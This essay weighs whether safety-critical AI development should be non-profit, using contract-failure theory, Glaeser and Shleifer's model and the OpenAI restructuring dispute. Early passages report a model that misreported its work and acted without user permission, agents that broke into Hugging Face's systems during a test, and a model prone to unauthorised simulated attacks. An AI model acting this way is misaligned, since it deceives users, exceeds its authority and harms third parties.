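# Should safety-critical AI development be provided on a non-profit basis?

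## What the question asks

Safety-critical AI development is the building, study and testing of AI systems that could do serious harm if their makers worked carelessly. Companies with investors build most of the leading models, while charities, small firms and government institutes do much of the outside testing and part of the safety research. Economists and lawyers have long argued over which services, such as hospitals and blood banks, should be provided by organisations that pay no profits to owners. That debate now includes AI. In *Economics and AI Risk*, Siegmann (2023) listed the ideal organisational structure for developing very powerful AI among the questions economists had yet to answer.

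A decision by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in September 2026 makes the question concrete. OpenAI had planned to launch a model named GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model wrote better than its earlier models and finished hard tasks with less human help. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, internal tests found that it sometimes misreported what it had done and continued with tasks without asking the user's permission. OpenAI dropped the launch a day before its annual developer conference, where it had presented new models in past years. It competes with Anthropic for software developers as customers.

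Suppose the results had been less clear and the safety team had asked for six more weeks of tests. Customers would have noticed the better writing on the first day, but probably never the extra testing. A developer that waits immediately loses sales and ground to competitors, so whoever decides needs a reason to wait other than customer demand. Would an organisation without owners have more of a reason? OpenAI has investors and held the model back anyway, so profit does not rule out caution. But OpenAI announced this decision itself. A developer that cut its testing short and released its model would have had nothing to announce, so the known cases are a poor guide to how often developers choose not to wait.

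### Which work is at issue

Building the models is by far the most expensive part. Frontier developers, the organisations that build the most capable general-purpose models of their time, need sums that few charities have ever raised. OpenAI's founders pledged $1 billion in 2015, and Microsoft alone has since put in more than $13 billion (Murray and Andhov, 2026, *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*).

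Safety research looks for ways to make models honest, controllable and easier to understand. It costs much less than developing frontier models, but competitors can often copy the results, so a company that pays for it cannot keep the whole benefit. Testing models for others is also comparatively cheap, but a test is worth little unless the tester is free to report bad results. Epoch AI, a non-profit that builds benchmarks for AI models, lists a grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 as its largest, less than a five-hundredth of the value of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. Donors can evidently fund an organisation of that size, but they may not be able to fund a frontier developer, so a non-profit basis may suit testing without suiting model development.

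The word "should" could also apply to different decisions. A legislature could forbid for-profit firms from building frontier models, a government could prefer non-profits when it commissions tests, or founders and donors could choose the non-profit form without any law requiring it. Evidence too weak to justify a ban might be enough for a founder, who has to pick a legal form anyway.

### What makes an organisation non-profit

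A non-profit is an organisation that may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to the people who control it. Economists call this rule the nondistribution constraint. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann writes in *The economics of nonprofit organizations* (2011) that such organisations cannot have owners, because an owner has both control and the right to leftover earnings, and in a non-profit the same people may not hold both. For American charities, the tax authority's page *Inurement/private benefit* states that no part of the net earnings may go to a private shareholder or to any individual with a personal interest in the organisation's activities. Reasonable pay for work is still lawful.

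A non-profit can take in more money than it spends, despite its name. FAR.AI, a Californian non-profit that does AI safety research, took in $24.3 million in 2024 and spent $8.6 million, according to tax-filing data on the website Siviq. It is allowed to keep the remaining $15.7 million for later work.

The constraint does not keep salaries low either. In 2016 OpenAI, then wholly a non-profit, paid one top researcher more than $1.9 million, as MIT Technology Review's *AI experts' salaries are topping $1 million* reports. Salaries and benefits took up over $7 million of the $11 million it spent in its first year. But as a non-profit it could not offer stock options, and so a share in its future value, as the New York Times's *A.I. Researchers Are Making More Than $1 Million* points out. This gap matters more now that pay at AI companies has soared. Barnes writes in *Quick takes* that fundraising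 limits hiring at METR, the non-profit she founded to test whether developers might lose control of their AI agents.

Hansmann warned in 1980 that non-profits may still manage to distribute earnings through inflated salaries and perquisites, in a passage quoted in Holmen's *The nonprofit theory revisited*. How well the ban on distributing earnings works therefore depends on how strictly someone enforces the requirement that pay be "reasonable".

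Between the charity that lives on gifts and the company that belongs to its shareholders lie several mixed forms.

| Form | Who may take the surplus, and who is in charge | Current AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Donation-funded non-profit | Nobody may take it; a board governs, and gifts pay for most of the work | METR |
| Trading non-profit | Nobody may take it; a board governs, and customers pay for some or all of the work | Epoch AI |
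| Mission-controlled company | Shareholders; a foundation or trust with a public purpose can choose directors or overrule owners | OpenAI Group, under the OpenAI Foundation |
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders; directors must weigh a stated public benefit against returns | Apollo Research |
| Ordinary company | Shareholders, who also elect the directors | Google DeepMind, as part of Alphabet |
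| State body | No private owner; a government controls it and taxes pay for it | UK AI Security Institute |

The rows overlap. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, but it also counts as mission-controlled because the OpenAI Foundation holds special rights over it, though only 26% of its shares. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* states that the Foundation controls the business. Murray and Andhov agree that it does formally, but describe the result in practice as a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder. The arrangement is older than AI. Eldar and Orberg list Novo Nordisk, Ikea, Carlsberg and Rolex among the companies that charitable foundations control, and they count both a majority of votes and the power to appoint the board as means of control.

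Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, left its non-profit sponsor in January 2026. It reserved one of three board seats for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations (Apollo Research, 2026). One seat in three gives the director influence but not control, so Apollo belongs in the row for public benefit corporations.

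The state body differs somewhat from the rest because it answers to ministers, not to a board or a market. The UK's institute tests other organisations' models. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the institute found GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

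Commercial aims can gradually replace an organisation's founding purpose even while its legal form stays the same. This is called mission drift, and a non-profit that comes to depend on a few large customers is as vulnerable to it as a company is.

### Why safety is hard to buy

Hidden quality is the part of a product's quality, in this case its safety, that buyers, regulators or courts cannot check well enough to reward or punish. One example is the patience of a night nurse in a nursing home, who works while the family is asleep and the inspector is off duty. In AI, even a careful examination of the finished product may miss safety problems. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents that the company had assigned a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Apollo Research argues that tests of the model's final version could not have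 caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do more of the deeper testing it recommends, but its point about timing does not depend on that interest.

Verification means that a buyer, a regulator or an independent tester checks whether a product is as safe as its maker claims. AI companies still do much of this checking themselves. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the non-profit AVERI to press for outside audits because, he argues, AI companies should not "grade their own homework". Good verification lets buyers see differences in quality that were hidden from them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) gives university rankings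 as a case where buyers now know much more than they used to.

A credence good is one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. A patient whose tooth has stopped hurting does not know whether it needed the filling. A firm whose coding agent reports that it has checked a program for security flaws is in much the same position. Even if the program runs and nobody breaks in, the firm cannot tell whether the agent made the check. An ordinary contract gives such buyers little protection, since they do not know when to complain. Economists call this contract failure, and Hansmann's explanation of why non-profits exist starts from it. Contract failure cannot be the whole explanation, because dental practices are mostly for-profit, as the CLS Blue Sky Blog article points out.

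Unsafe AI can harm third parties, people who neither bought nor sold the product, and the price does not reflect that harm. A lorry with worn brakes endangers other drivers as well as the haulier's customers. Similarly, Hugging Face had no part in the test that led OpenAI's agents into its systems. Many of the publicly known incidents with OpenAI's agents involved models that the company never planned to release, so customers could not have prevented them by choosing products more carefully. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, explains more generally that markets may supply too little safety because the developer bears the cost, while much of the benefit goes to everyone, including rivals who can wait for others to pay.

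Suppose that six more weeks of tests would cost a developer $50 million and prevent $200 million in expected harm, so the tests are worth doing. If only a fifth of that harm would come back to the developer, through lost customers, lawsuits or fines, testing saves it only $40 million, and a developer that counts only its own money ships early. The developer's share of the harm is smaller when quality is hidden, because nobody can trace the harm to inadequate testing, and when the harm falls on third parties, because they have no purchases to withhold. Verification and stricter liability would increase that share. The nondistribution constraint leaves it unchanged but changes who may keep the $10 million that the developer gains by skipping the tests.

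### Profit, pay and price

Arguments about non-profits often conflate three separate questions: whether an organisation may distribute profit, whether it pays the people who supply it, and whether it charges recipients. A non-profit blood bank can pay its donors, and a for-profit one can collect blood from volunteers. Either could charge hospitals for the blood or, with enough outside funding, give it away.

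AI testers have already tried several of the combinations. METR, Epoch AI and FAR.AI are all non-profits with paid staff, but they differ on whether the developer should pay. METR accepts no compensation for evaluating the models of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, but it uses large amounts of free model access from them. Epoch AI sells some of its work to AI companies. Its *Support us* page explains that it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, so that it does not subsidise its partners by accident, and that it puts any profit back into its mission. FAR.AI charges for-profit developers market rates where practical, but caps revenue from them at 10% of its total revenue, according to its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*. Apollo Research can now pay profits to investors, and philanthropists still fund part of its research.

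For a tester, the source of its money may matter more than its legal form. METR seems to have tightened its rules for this reason. Barnes wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, within limits, but METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Epoch AI invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, so its reserves grow with the industry it measures. The people who control Epoch AI are not allowed to keep that gain for themselves, but managers can still want larger reserves.

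### Two claims, and what the answer turns on

The case for non-profit provision rests on two claims that need separate evidence. One is that profit lowers hidden quality, because owners who may keep any savings have a reason to spend less on safety measures that nobody can check. OpenAI's founders had a similar worry. AI Safety Newsletter's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring* describes the original non-profit structure as a way to keep profit motives from pushing the organisation into risky development decisions.

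The other claim is that paying people to do something makes them less willing to do it for its own sake or for others. Economists call this crowding out. The British social scientist Richard Titmuss made the idea famous with his work on blood donation.

OpenAI's salary of $1.9 million shows how the two claims differ. It is no objection to the claim about profit, because in 2016 no shareholder stood to gain from cheap testing. But if payment crowds out altruism, a salary that large is a worry whatever the organisation's legal form. The opposite case would be a company that seeks profit but relies on unpaid volunteers to report dangerous behaviour in its models. Since AI researchers draw salaries under every form in the table, evidence that payment harms blood donation does not by itself favour a non-profit developer over a for-profit one.

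A developer's legal form matters less if outside testers can measure safety well, because buyers and regulators can then reward it. If testers can't, safety depends more on the motives of the people in charge, so it matters whether the nondistribution constraint changes those motives in practice. Managers who can never take a dividend may still want to grow, gain prestige or be first, and each of these is a reason to release early.

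Scale is also a problem, because a careful developer that cannot pay to build frontier models leaves them to others, and the world is no safer if those others take less care. Even a rich non-profit would have competitors. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could keep pace, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX endorsed the view, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Executives who ask for a joint slowdown presumably doubt that any one developer can hold back alone for long, and a non-profit racing against them would face the same difficulty.

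## The case for non-profit provision

Economists studied why some services are provided without profit long before AI was sold commercially, starting with hospitals. In 1958, for-profit hospitals had only about 3% of American hospital beds, private non-profits had about 30%, and governments had the rest. In *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, Arrow (1963) thought the small for-profit share needed explaining, since a hospital's services are not very different from a hotel's and the profit motive might well make it more efficient. He suggested that subsidies from governments and donors may make non-profit hospitals cheaper for patients, or that patients and the doctors who refer them may distrust anyone who profits from illness.

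The rest of Arrow's argument supports the explanation from distrust. A car buyer knows little about how the car is made but has a fair idea of what it will do for her. A patient often has no such idea about a treatment, and both he and the doctor are aware that she knows much more. Someone with a severe illness also can't learn from repeated purchases. Insurance against treatments that fail would solve the problem, because the patient would pay only for results. Without it, he has to trust the doctor to do her best, and a doctor who wants that trust has to avoid seeming motivated by money. Arrow wrote that "the very word, 'profit,' is a signal that denies the trust relations."

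This explains why patients might prefer a hospital without owners. It doesn't show that they are right to prefer one, because a hospital can look unselfish and still neglect its patients. Arrow called his study exploratory and was wary of drawing policy conclusions from it.

### Contract failure

Henry Hansmann's 1980 theory of contract failure gives a reason why the patients may be right. In *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law*, Hansmann (1981) illustrates it with CARE, a charity that sends food to poor countries. Suppose a company offered to send 100 pounds of dried milk to hungry children in Africa for every $10 it received. The person paying would never meet the children, so the owners could send less milk, or none, and keep the difference. The managers of a non-profit could also send less milk, but they would gain much less by it because of the nondistribution constraint.

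The constraint is useful because outsiders can check whether it is being followed. An inspector who doesn't know whether the milk arrived can still read the accounts to see whether the directors took the surplus.

Hansmann sees the same difficulty in scientific research and in personal services. A donor to heart research can't tell whether her gift led to more of it, and a parent can't judge much of what happens at a day-care centre. These problems also arise in AI safety work. A foundation that pays for tests of a chatbot used by millions of other people is in much the same position as CARE's donors. One that pays for research into making models honest is like the donor to heart research, and a hospital that buys a diagnostic model has to rely on the developer's discretion, as a parent relies on the day-care centre's. The donors have the weakest protection, because a dissatisfied customer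 can go elsewhere next time.

Contract failure also occurs in car repair, which, like dentistry, is mostly for-profit. Shaviro (1997), in *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status*, uses car repair to test the explanation. A driver who agrees to $2,000 of engine work will probably never find out whether the car needed it, yet Shaviro knew of no non-profit garages. Hansmann had already considered this case and thought that people who buy something for their own use rarely face contract failure bad enough to call for the non-profit form, which he described as "a rather crude consumer protection device". Shaviro doubts that drivers can judge a repair any better than patients can judge a treatment.

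Shaviro's own explanation is that taking away the profit motive reassures customers only if they believe a better motive will replace it. Charities, universities and public radio stations attract people who care about the work and may accept lower pay for it, and customers know this. Few people feel that way about car repair. If Shaviro is right, the non-profit form should suit AI safety research, which draws many people who worry about the technology. It is less clear that customers would expect the same commitment from the sales staff of a large developer.

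### Why a founder might give up the profits

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, turned Hansmann's idea into a small mathematical model of why even a self-interested founder might give up the right to take profits. The founder first chooses a legal form, then sells her product at a price that depends on the quality buyers expect. She decides what quality to deliver only after they have paid. Buyers may notice poor quality, but they can't prove it in court.

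The numbers in this example are illustrative. The founder promises a quality of 1 and delivers quality q, at a cost of q²/2. Improvements therefore cost more as quality rises. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 costs 0.015, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 costs 0.085. At quality q, a very small improvement costs q times its size. The founder dislikes falling short of her promise, either because she cares about her customers or because she minds what people think of her. Each unit of shortfall bothers her as much as losing an amount b, which is 0.4 here.

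If she owns a company, she keeps the price P minus the cost. Once buyers have paid, she chooses q to maximise

P − q²/2 − 0.4(1 − q).

Lowering quality a little saves her q per unit but causes her discomfort worth 0.4 per unit. She keeps lowering it while the saving exceeds the discomfort, and stops at q = 0.4.

In a non-profit she can't take the surplus home, but she can spend it on perks such as a better office, longer holidays or a lighter workload. A dollar of perks is worth less to her than a dollar in cash, because with the cash she could buy the same things or something she liked more. Let d, the worth to her of a dollar spent on perks, be 0.5. She now maximises

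0.5(P − q²/2) − 0.4(1 − q).

A dollar saved is now worth only 50 cents to her, while the shortfall bothers her as much as before. She stops cutting where 0.5q = 0.4, at q = 0.8, which is twice the quality she would deliver at the company. In general, the company delivers quality b and the non-profit delivers b/d.

The formula also shows when the constraint achieves little. If the founder doesn't mind falling short, b is 0 and she delivers nothing under either form. Non-profit status multiplies the care she already takes, so it has no effect if she takes none. It also does little if she values perks almost as much as cash. With d at 0.9, quality rises only from 0.4 to about 0.44.

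A high d seems quite possible in AI. The head of an AI laboratory could spend a surplus on chips to train a larger model, and may want that as much as money, whereas the director of a nursing home may get limited pleasure from a grander office. Glaeser and Shleifer point out that non-profits typically have boards of donors, or of people with no use for the perks, who can limit such spending. In an AI laboratory, those would have to be directors who don't much mind if a competitor trains the larger model first.

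### When the form pays

Buyers in the model can't enforce quality, but they can see the legal form and predict the resulting quality. They pay 10 − m(1 − q), where q is the quality they expect and m is the amount they deduct for each unit by which it falls short of 1. The founder's choice of legal form then depends on m.

| m | Form | Quality | Price | Cost | Surplus | Worth of surplus to founder | Discomfort | Founder's gain |
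|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Non-profit | 0.8 | 7.60 | 0.32 | 7.28 | 3.64 | 0.08 | 3.56 |
| 12 | For-profit | 0.4 | 2.80 | 0.08 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 2.48 |
| 4 | Non-profit | 0.8 | 9.20 | 0.32 | 8.88 | 4.44 | 0.08 | 4.36 |
| 4 | For-profit | 0.4 | 7.60 | 0.08 | 7.52 | 7.52 | 0.24 | 7.28 |

When m is 12, buyers expect to lose so much from a company's poor quality that they offer it only 2.80. They offer the non-profit 7.60. The founder gets only half the benefit of the non-profit's surplus and still comes out ahead, so she gives up the profits for her own good. When m is 4, the gap between the prices shrinks to 1.60, which is too little to make up for losing the cash, and she sets up a company. The two forms are equally attractive to her at m = 9.84, and above that she prefers the non-profit. (The formal statement of this result in Glaeser and Shleifer has the direction reversed.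 This is evidently a misprint, since their proof and their discussion both have it the right way round.)

The table also shows that the non-profit wastes half of its surplus at m = 4. The surplus is 8.88, but the founder spends it on perks worth only 4.44 to her. By comparison, raising quality q from 0.4 to 0.8 costs only 0.24. The waste would be smaller if the organisation spent its surplus on something other people valued, such as published safety research.

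If somebody could prove the founder's quality to buyers, she would do better than under either form. A company with a proven quality of 1 could charge 10, spend 0.5 and keep 9.5, whatever the value of m. Glaeser and Shleifer give diamonds as an example. Buyers can't judge a diamond well, but diamond sellers are for-profit because the Gemological Institute of America often certifies the stones. The institute is a non-profit, presumably to reassure buyers that the sellers can't easily corrupt it. The equivalent in AI would be for-profit developers with non-profit testers, at least for the kinds of safety that a tester can measure.

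High profits make the non-profit form less attractive to founders. Suppose buyers would pay 20 instead of 10 for a product of full quality, with m still at 12. The founder's gain would be 12.48 with a company and 8.56 with a non-profit, so she would now choose the company. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a non-profit. The founder of a research laboratory gives up little by renouncing profits before it has a product, but a great deal once it has one that earns billions.

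A non-profit's founder may later want to convert it into a company. If she can take its money this way after buyers have paid for higher quality, she has the same reason to cut corners as any owner, and non-profit status is a weak commitment to quality. American law restricts what happens to the profits in such conversions, which have been common among hospitals. Glaeser and Shleifer therefore consider the commitment fairly credible, although they note some abuses.

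### Harm to people outside the sale

So far buyers have borne all the harm. Suppose instead that each unit of shortfall in quality does 12 units of harm, 4 to buyers and 8 to people outside the sale. The price reflects only the harm to buyers. A company is then worth 7.28 to the founder and a non-profit 4.36, so the founder sets up a company. It delivers a quality of 0.4, and the shortfall of 0.6 does 4.8 units of harm to outsiders. A non-profit would have limited that harm to 1.6, but the founder has no reason to choose one.

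This limits what contract failure can justify in AI. Founders choose the non-profit form voluntarily when buyers bear the harm, because those buyers pay more to non-profits. If the harm falls on strangers, a founder will choose it only if someone compensates her, the law compels her, or she cares enough about strangers to accept the loss. Arrow treated these two problems separately. His example of harm to outsiders was a person who skips a vaccination and then infects others. The remedies he named were subsidies, taxes and compulsion, and he did not suggest that non-profit clinics would help.

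In the example, forcing the founder to run a non-profit would produce a net gain of only 0.28. She would lose 2.92, outsiders would gain 3.2, and buyers would break even under both forms because they pay exactly what they expect the product to be worth. If each unit of shortfall did outsiders 7 of harm instead of 8, they would gain 2.8, and the requirement would produce a net loss.

Anyone who thinks careless AI development could cause a catastrophe would put the harm to outsiders far higher, which would easily justify the requirement. But the requirement would still be far from solving the problem. If each unit of shortfall did outsiders 100 of harm, they would still suffer 20 under the non-profit, because its founder delivers 0.8 regardless of the harm to outsiders, unless her own dislike of the shortfall grows with the danger. A fine for each unit of shortfall could push either kind of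 founder closer to 1, if someone could measure the shortfall.

Donors can also act on behalf of outsiders. In the model, a gift to a non-profit can improve quality, whereas a company's owner would add the money to her profit and still stop at q = b. Glaeser and Shleifer assume here that each extra dollar of perks is worth less to the founder than the one before, so the founder of a richer non-profit is less keen to save on quality. If a large gift reduced the value of an extra dollar of perks from 50 cents to 40, quality would rise from 0.8 to 1, even without a contract that specified what the donors wanted.

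Glaeser and Shleifer think dependence on donations is probably the most important reason an organisation becomes a non-profit. They also expect donors to give less as an organisation earns more from other sources, since another gift then makes less difference. Both points support non-profit status more strongly for outside testing and safety research than for a developer with billions in revenue.

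### Savings that no contract forbids

A buyer with enough power might try to write a better contract. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, studied a buyer as powerful as a government and found that its contracts would still allow some damaging cost cuts. Their main example is a private prison. The government can specify the number of cells and the meals, but it can't foresee every situation that will arise. A contractor may be able to save money by hiring cheaper or fewer guards, which makes the prison more dangerous without breaching the contract.

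Suppose a contractor that owns a prison spends 5 in time and effort to find a way to save 8, and the saving makes the prison worse by 6. The contractor gains 3, because the contract price stays the same, but society as a whole loses 3. In Hart and colleagues' model, the contractor cuts costs too much because it ignores this damage. A government employee has less reason to look for such savings, because he needs his employer's approval to carry them out and receives only part of the benefit.

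A rule for AI developers could have the same gap. If a government required every developer to test its models for dangerous abilities before release, a developer could comply with a shorter test, less experienced testers or weaker attempts to make the model misbehave. Hart and colleagues assume for simplicity that, leaving aside the owner's effort, the damage from a cost cut never exceeds the saving. This need not hold in AI, where cutting a week of testing could lead to losses many times larger than the saving.

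Their model also contains an argument for private ownership. A contractor that finds a way to improve quality can negotiate a higher price and, in the model, receives half of the gain, which is usually a stronger incentive than a government employee has. But the contractor gets paid for the improvement only because the government can see it, even though neither side could prove it in court. If the buyer can't see a developer's extra safety at all, the developer can't negotiate a higher price for it, so it keeps the incentive to cut costs and loses much of the incentive to improve.

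Hart and colleagues compared private contractors with government employees and did not model non-profits. Like the contractor, the manager of a non-profit can replace experienced testers with cheaper ones without an official's permission, but she faces different limits on what she may do with the money saved. The case for non-profits therefore still depends on the value of d in Glaeser and Shleifer's model.

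### The argument in AI

OpenAI (2015) said that, as a non-profit, it would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and could therefore concentrate on benefiting humanity. It was a new research organisation without customers to protect, so contract failure between buyer and seller can't have been the main reason for choosing this form. The founders had wider dangers in mind. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015), they noted how hard it was to predict the damage AI could do to society if built or used incorrectly. They also wanted AI to be as widely and evenly distributed as possible, which is a concern about who holds power.

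The announcement also fits Shaviro's point about motives. OpenAI said it hoped its goal and structure would matter most to "the best in the field". If the non-profit form attracted researchers who cared more than most about safety, it would raise b as well as lower d. This effect depends on who chooses to join, so it could occur even if high pay never weakened anyone's wish to do good.

In 2019 OpenAI decided that it needed billions of dollars for computing and staff. It wrote that no existing legal structure it knew of struck the right balance between raising capital and serving its mission, so it set up a company under the non-profit's control and limited what investors could earn from it.

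When OpenAI later planned to end that control, its critics wrote the most detailed defence of non-profit control in AI so far, *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025). It is an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise OpenAI's charity. The signatories included former OpenAI employees, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart. Hart had also co-written the study of prisons. They asked the attorneys general to stop OpenAI from handing its business to a public benefit corporation and leaving the non-profit with shares in it.

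Much of the letter is about who could take the directors to court. The non-profit's directors had a legal duty to put its purpose first. That purpose was to ensure that all of humanity benefits from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which OpenAI means AI that acts largely on its own and does most work of economic value better than people can. The attorneys general could enforce this duty on the public's behalf. The signatories argued that under the plan, the directors would owe no such duty to the public, and only shareholders could sue over the balance between profit and public benefit. Shareholders would usually have a financial reason to favour profit.

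An attorney general enforcing this duty can find out who appoints the directors and where the profits go, but is no better able than a customer to judge whether a model needed another six weeks of tests. Legal enforcement therefore protects the organisation's structure much better than it protects safety directly, and the public still has to hope that the structure leads to safer decisions.

OpenAI's charter promises that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. For a company, keeping this promise could wipe out much of what its shareholders had invested. A non-profit without investors has no owners whose wealth depends on winning, so its directors could keep the promise more easily. OpenAI did take on investors, but their agreements put the charter first, even if they lost some or all of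 their money. *Not for Private Gain* warns that a public benefit corporation could easily drop the commitment.

The signatories used the same reasoning against OpenAI's claim that it needed a conventional structure to compete. Winning the race would serve OpenAI's mission only if humanity were better off with OpenAI ahead than with a rival ahead. In their view, the most significant difference between OpenAI and its rivals was its duty to put humanity first, and the plan would remove that difference. This is a good reply to anyone who defends the plan as serving the mission, but it assumes that the duty had made OpenAI behave better.

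The letter's own evidence gives some reason for doubt. The signatories complained that OpenAI had rushed safety tests to meet a release date and broken a promise to give 20% of its computing power to its AGI safety team. Both complaints concern years when the non-profit was in control. The signatories conceded that the existing safeguards had not stopped managers from trying to remove them, and they asked for a board with more independence, staff and information. They may be right that losing the non-profit's control would have made matters worse, but the events they describe show that its formal control was not enough.

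Contract failure plays only a small part in the letter, mainly through the donors, who had given $130.5 million to a non-profit and could not take it back. Glaeser and Shleifer describe such donors as the people who most need protection from a later change of purpose. The letter says much more about harm to the public and quotes OpenAI's warning that a misaligned superintelligence could do grievous harm to the world.

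The argument also relies on distrust of private power. The signatories quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said in 2019 that a successful AGI developer might capture nearly all future wealth, and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". This objection would apply even to a perfectly safe AGI, so it doesn't depend on hidden quality. The nondistribution constraint stops the people in charge from keeping the money, but it does less to limit their power. Hansmann explains that the board of a non-profit can be autonomous and choose its own successors. Such a board would control AGI without answering to voters or shareholders.

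A footnote in *Not for Private Gain* makes its claim more modest than the rest of the letter suggests. The signatories do not rule out that a commercial enterprise could, in principle, build AGI responsibly. They argue that OpenAI promised to meet a higher standard, benefited from its charitable structure and should not be free to discard that structure under the pressure it was meant to resist. This is a strong argument against letting an existing charity go back on its purpose, but it gives much less support to a law requiring Google or Anthropic to become non-profits, since neither made the same promise.

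O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) do want to change companies that made no such promise. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, they propose that the core AI laboratories could become non-profits with a social purpose and collective ownership. They argue that an economy devoted to growth pushes developers into an arms race for profit, data and market dominance, and that AI built under those conditions is unlikely to serve human wellbeing or respect environmental limits. They belong to the post-growth school, which holds that rich countries should stop pursuing growth in national income.

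Contract failure has almost no role in this argument. O'Neill and colleagues think that even a customer who could judge a model's safety perfectly would still be buying it from a company with harmful aims. They are concerned with harm to society and the environment, and with the concentration of wealth and power. This is why they also ask for collective ownership, which is hard to reconcile with Hansmann's view that a non-profit has no owners. They seem to mean something closer to a cooperative, in which workers or the public would take part in decisions. They also see a strong case for national control of AI development, or for an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the physics centre near Geneva, because everyone has a stake in the technology, not only developers' employees.

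Their proposal deals with the race more directly than a change at OpenAI alone could, because it would cover all the leading laboratories. Converting them all should slow them down if they race mainly for the money that owners hope to make. But if the people in charge mostly want to be first, or fear what a rival would do with the technology, they would have nearly as much reason to hurry as before.

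## The case for for-profit provision

O'Neill and colleagues blame the pursuit of profit for careless AI development. Defenders of for-profit provision reply that it can also encourage care, because many customers want safer products. They also argue that companies can raise money that non-profits can't and are easier to hold to account. In their view, a buyer learns little from an organisation's non-profit status.

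### Safety that customers will pay for

If a travel agency's website chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency may lose business or face a penalty. It should therefore be willing to pay more for a chatbot that makes fewer such mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this example mathematically, with one provider supplying a language model to several competing firms.

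The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to give its model. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the fee for access. After that, each firm can add safety training using data from its own business. Finally, the firms decide how much to sell. The provider and the firms all seek only profit and know what happened at the earlier stages.

In the main version of the model, accidents cost the provider nothing directly. It has a reason to prevent them because a safer model saves the firms money, so they will accept a higher fee. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

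a + b/x^β,

where x is the amount of safety training behind its product, a is what the unit would cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how expensive accidents are, and β measures how quickly training reduces them. If β is 1, doubling the training halves the cost of accidents.

A firm that adds training pays for fewer accidents, and its lower costs let it take sales from its rivals. Those extra sales are partly the rivals' loss, so they add less to the industry's profit than to the firm's own. Competing firms therefore spend more on safety than they would if they agreed to maximise their joint profit.

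The table applies Tsoy's formulas to an illustrative case in which β is 1, the firms' products are moderately similar and the provider does almost no safety training. The units are arbitrary.

| Number of firms | Training that maximises joint profit | Training each firm chooses | Training that maximises joint profit plus consumers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 160 | 185 | 212 |
| 5 | 100 | 153 | 158 |

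In the five-firm market, each firm spends about 50% more on safety than the firms would choose jointly. But it spends less than each firm in the two-firm market, because it sells less and so saves less by making each sale safer. Competition raises safety spending only relative to what the firms would choose jointly, and adding competitors can lower it.

The last column also includes what consumers gain from buying the firms' products. By that measure, both groups of firms spend slightly or considerably too little, though with eight or more firms in this example they would spend too much. The measure leaves out any harm accidents do to those consumers.

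Tsoy finds that the provider may spend too little on making its model safer, because it has to spend the money before it negotiates fees with each firm separately. Suppose that extra training would cost the provider $3 million and save each of five firms $1 million. The firms would gain by paying for it together. But if the provider and each firm have equal bargaining power and the fee is a flat subscription, the provider gets back half of each firm's saving, or $2.5 million in all, so it doesn't do the training. It would usually recover even less if it charged by use. Tsoy also finds that competition among the firms can increase the provider's spending by making each firm keener to have a safer model.

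Tsoy limits the model to lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks. The travel agency has a reason to prevent bad advice because its own customers complain. If the same language model helped somebody build a weapon, most of the victims would not be the agency's customers, and it would have little reason to pay to prevent the attack. The main model also has only one provider, so it doesn't cover a race between several frontier developers.

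The model also assumes that the firms know how much safety training the provider has done when they bargain over the fee, and this assumption matters just as much. If they couldn't tell, they wouldn't pay extra for it, and a provider interested only in profit wouldn't do it. The model gives good reason to expect companies to pay for safety that their customers can see, but it doesn't cover hidden quality. A non-profit provider could charge the same higher fees for a visibly safer AI model, so the argument defends for-profit provision without showing that it is better.

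### Raising capital

Hansmann, who developed the theory of contract failure, also gave one of the strongest arguments against relying on non-profits. *The Rationale for Exempting Nonprofit Organizations from Corporate Income Taxation* (1981) points out that non-profits can't sell ownership shares, which leaves them with gifts, loans and their own surpluses.

A non-profit cannot easily expand its donations, loans or surplus quickly. People who can benefit from other donors' gifts have a reason to give less themselves. Lenders want security, and an organisation that relied almost entirely on loans would miss its payments in any bad year. An organisation has a surplus only once it is already taking in more than it spends.

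A non-profit that starts with $100 million and earns 10% a year on it would need about 24 years to reach $1 billion. If lenders matched each dollar it owned with a loan at 5% interest, it would still need about 12 years. A company with a convincing plan could raise the same amount within months by selling shares.

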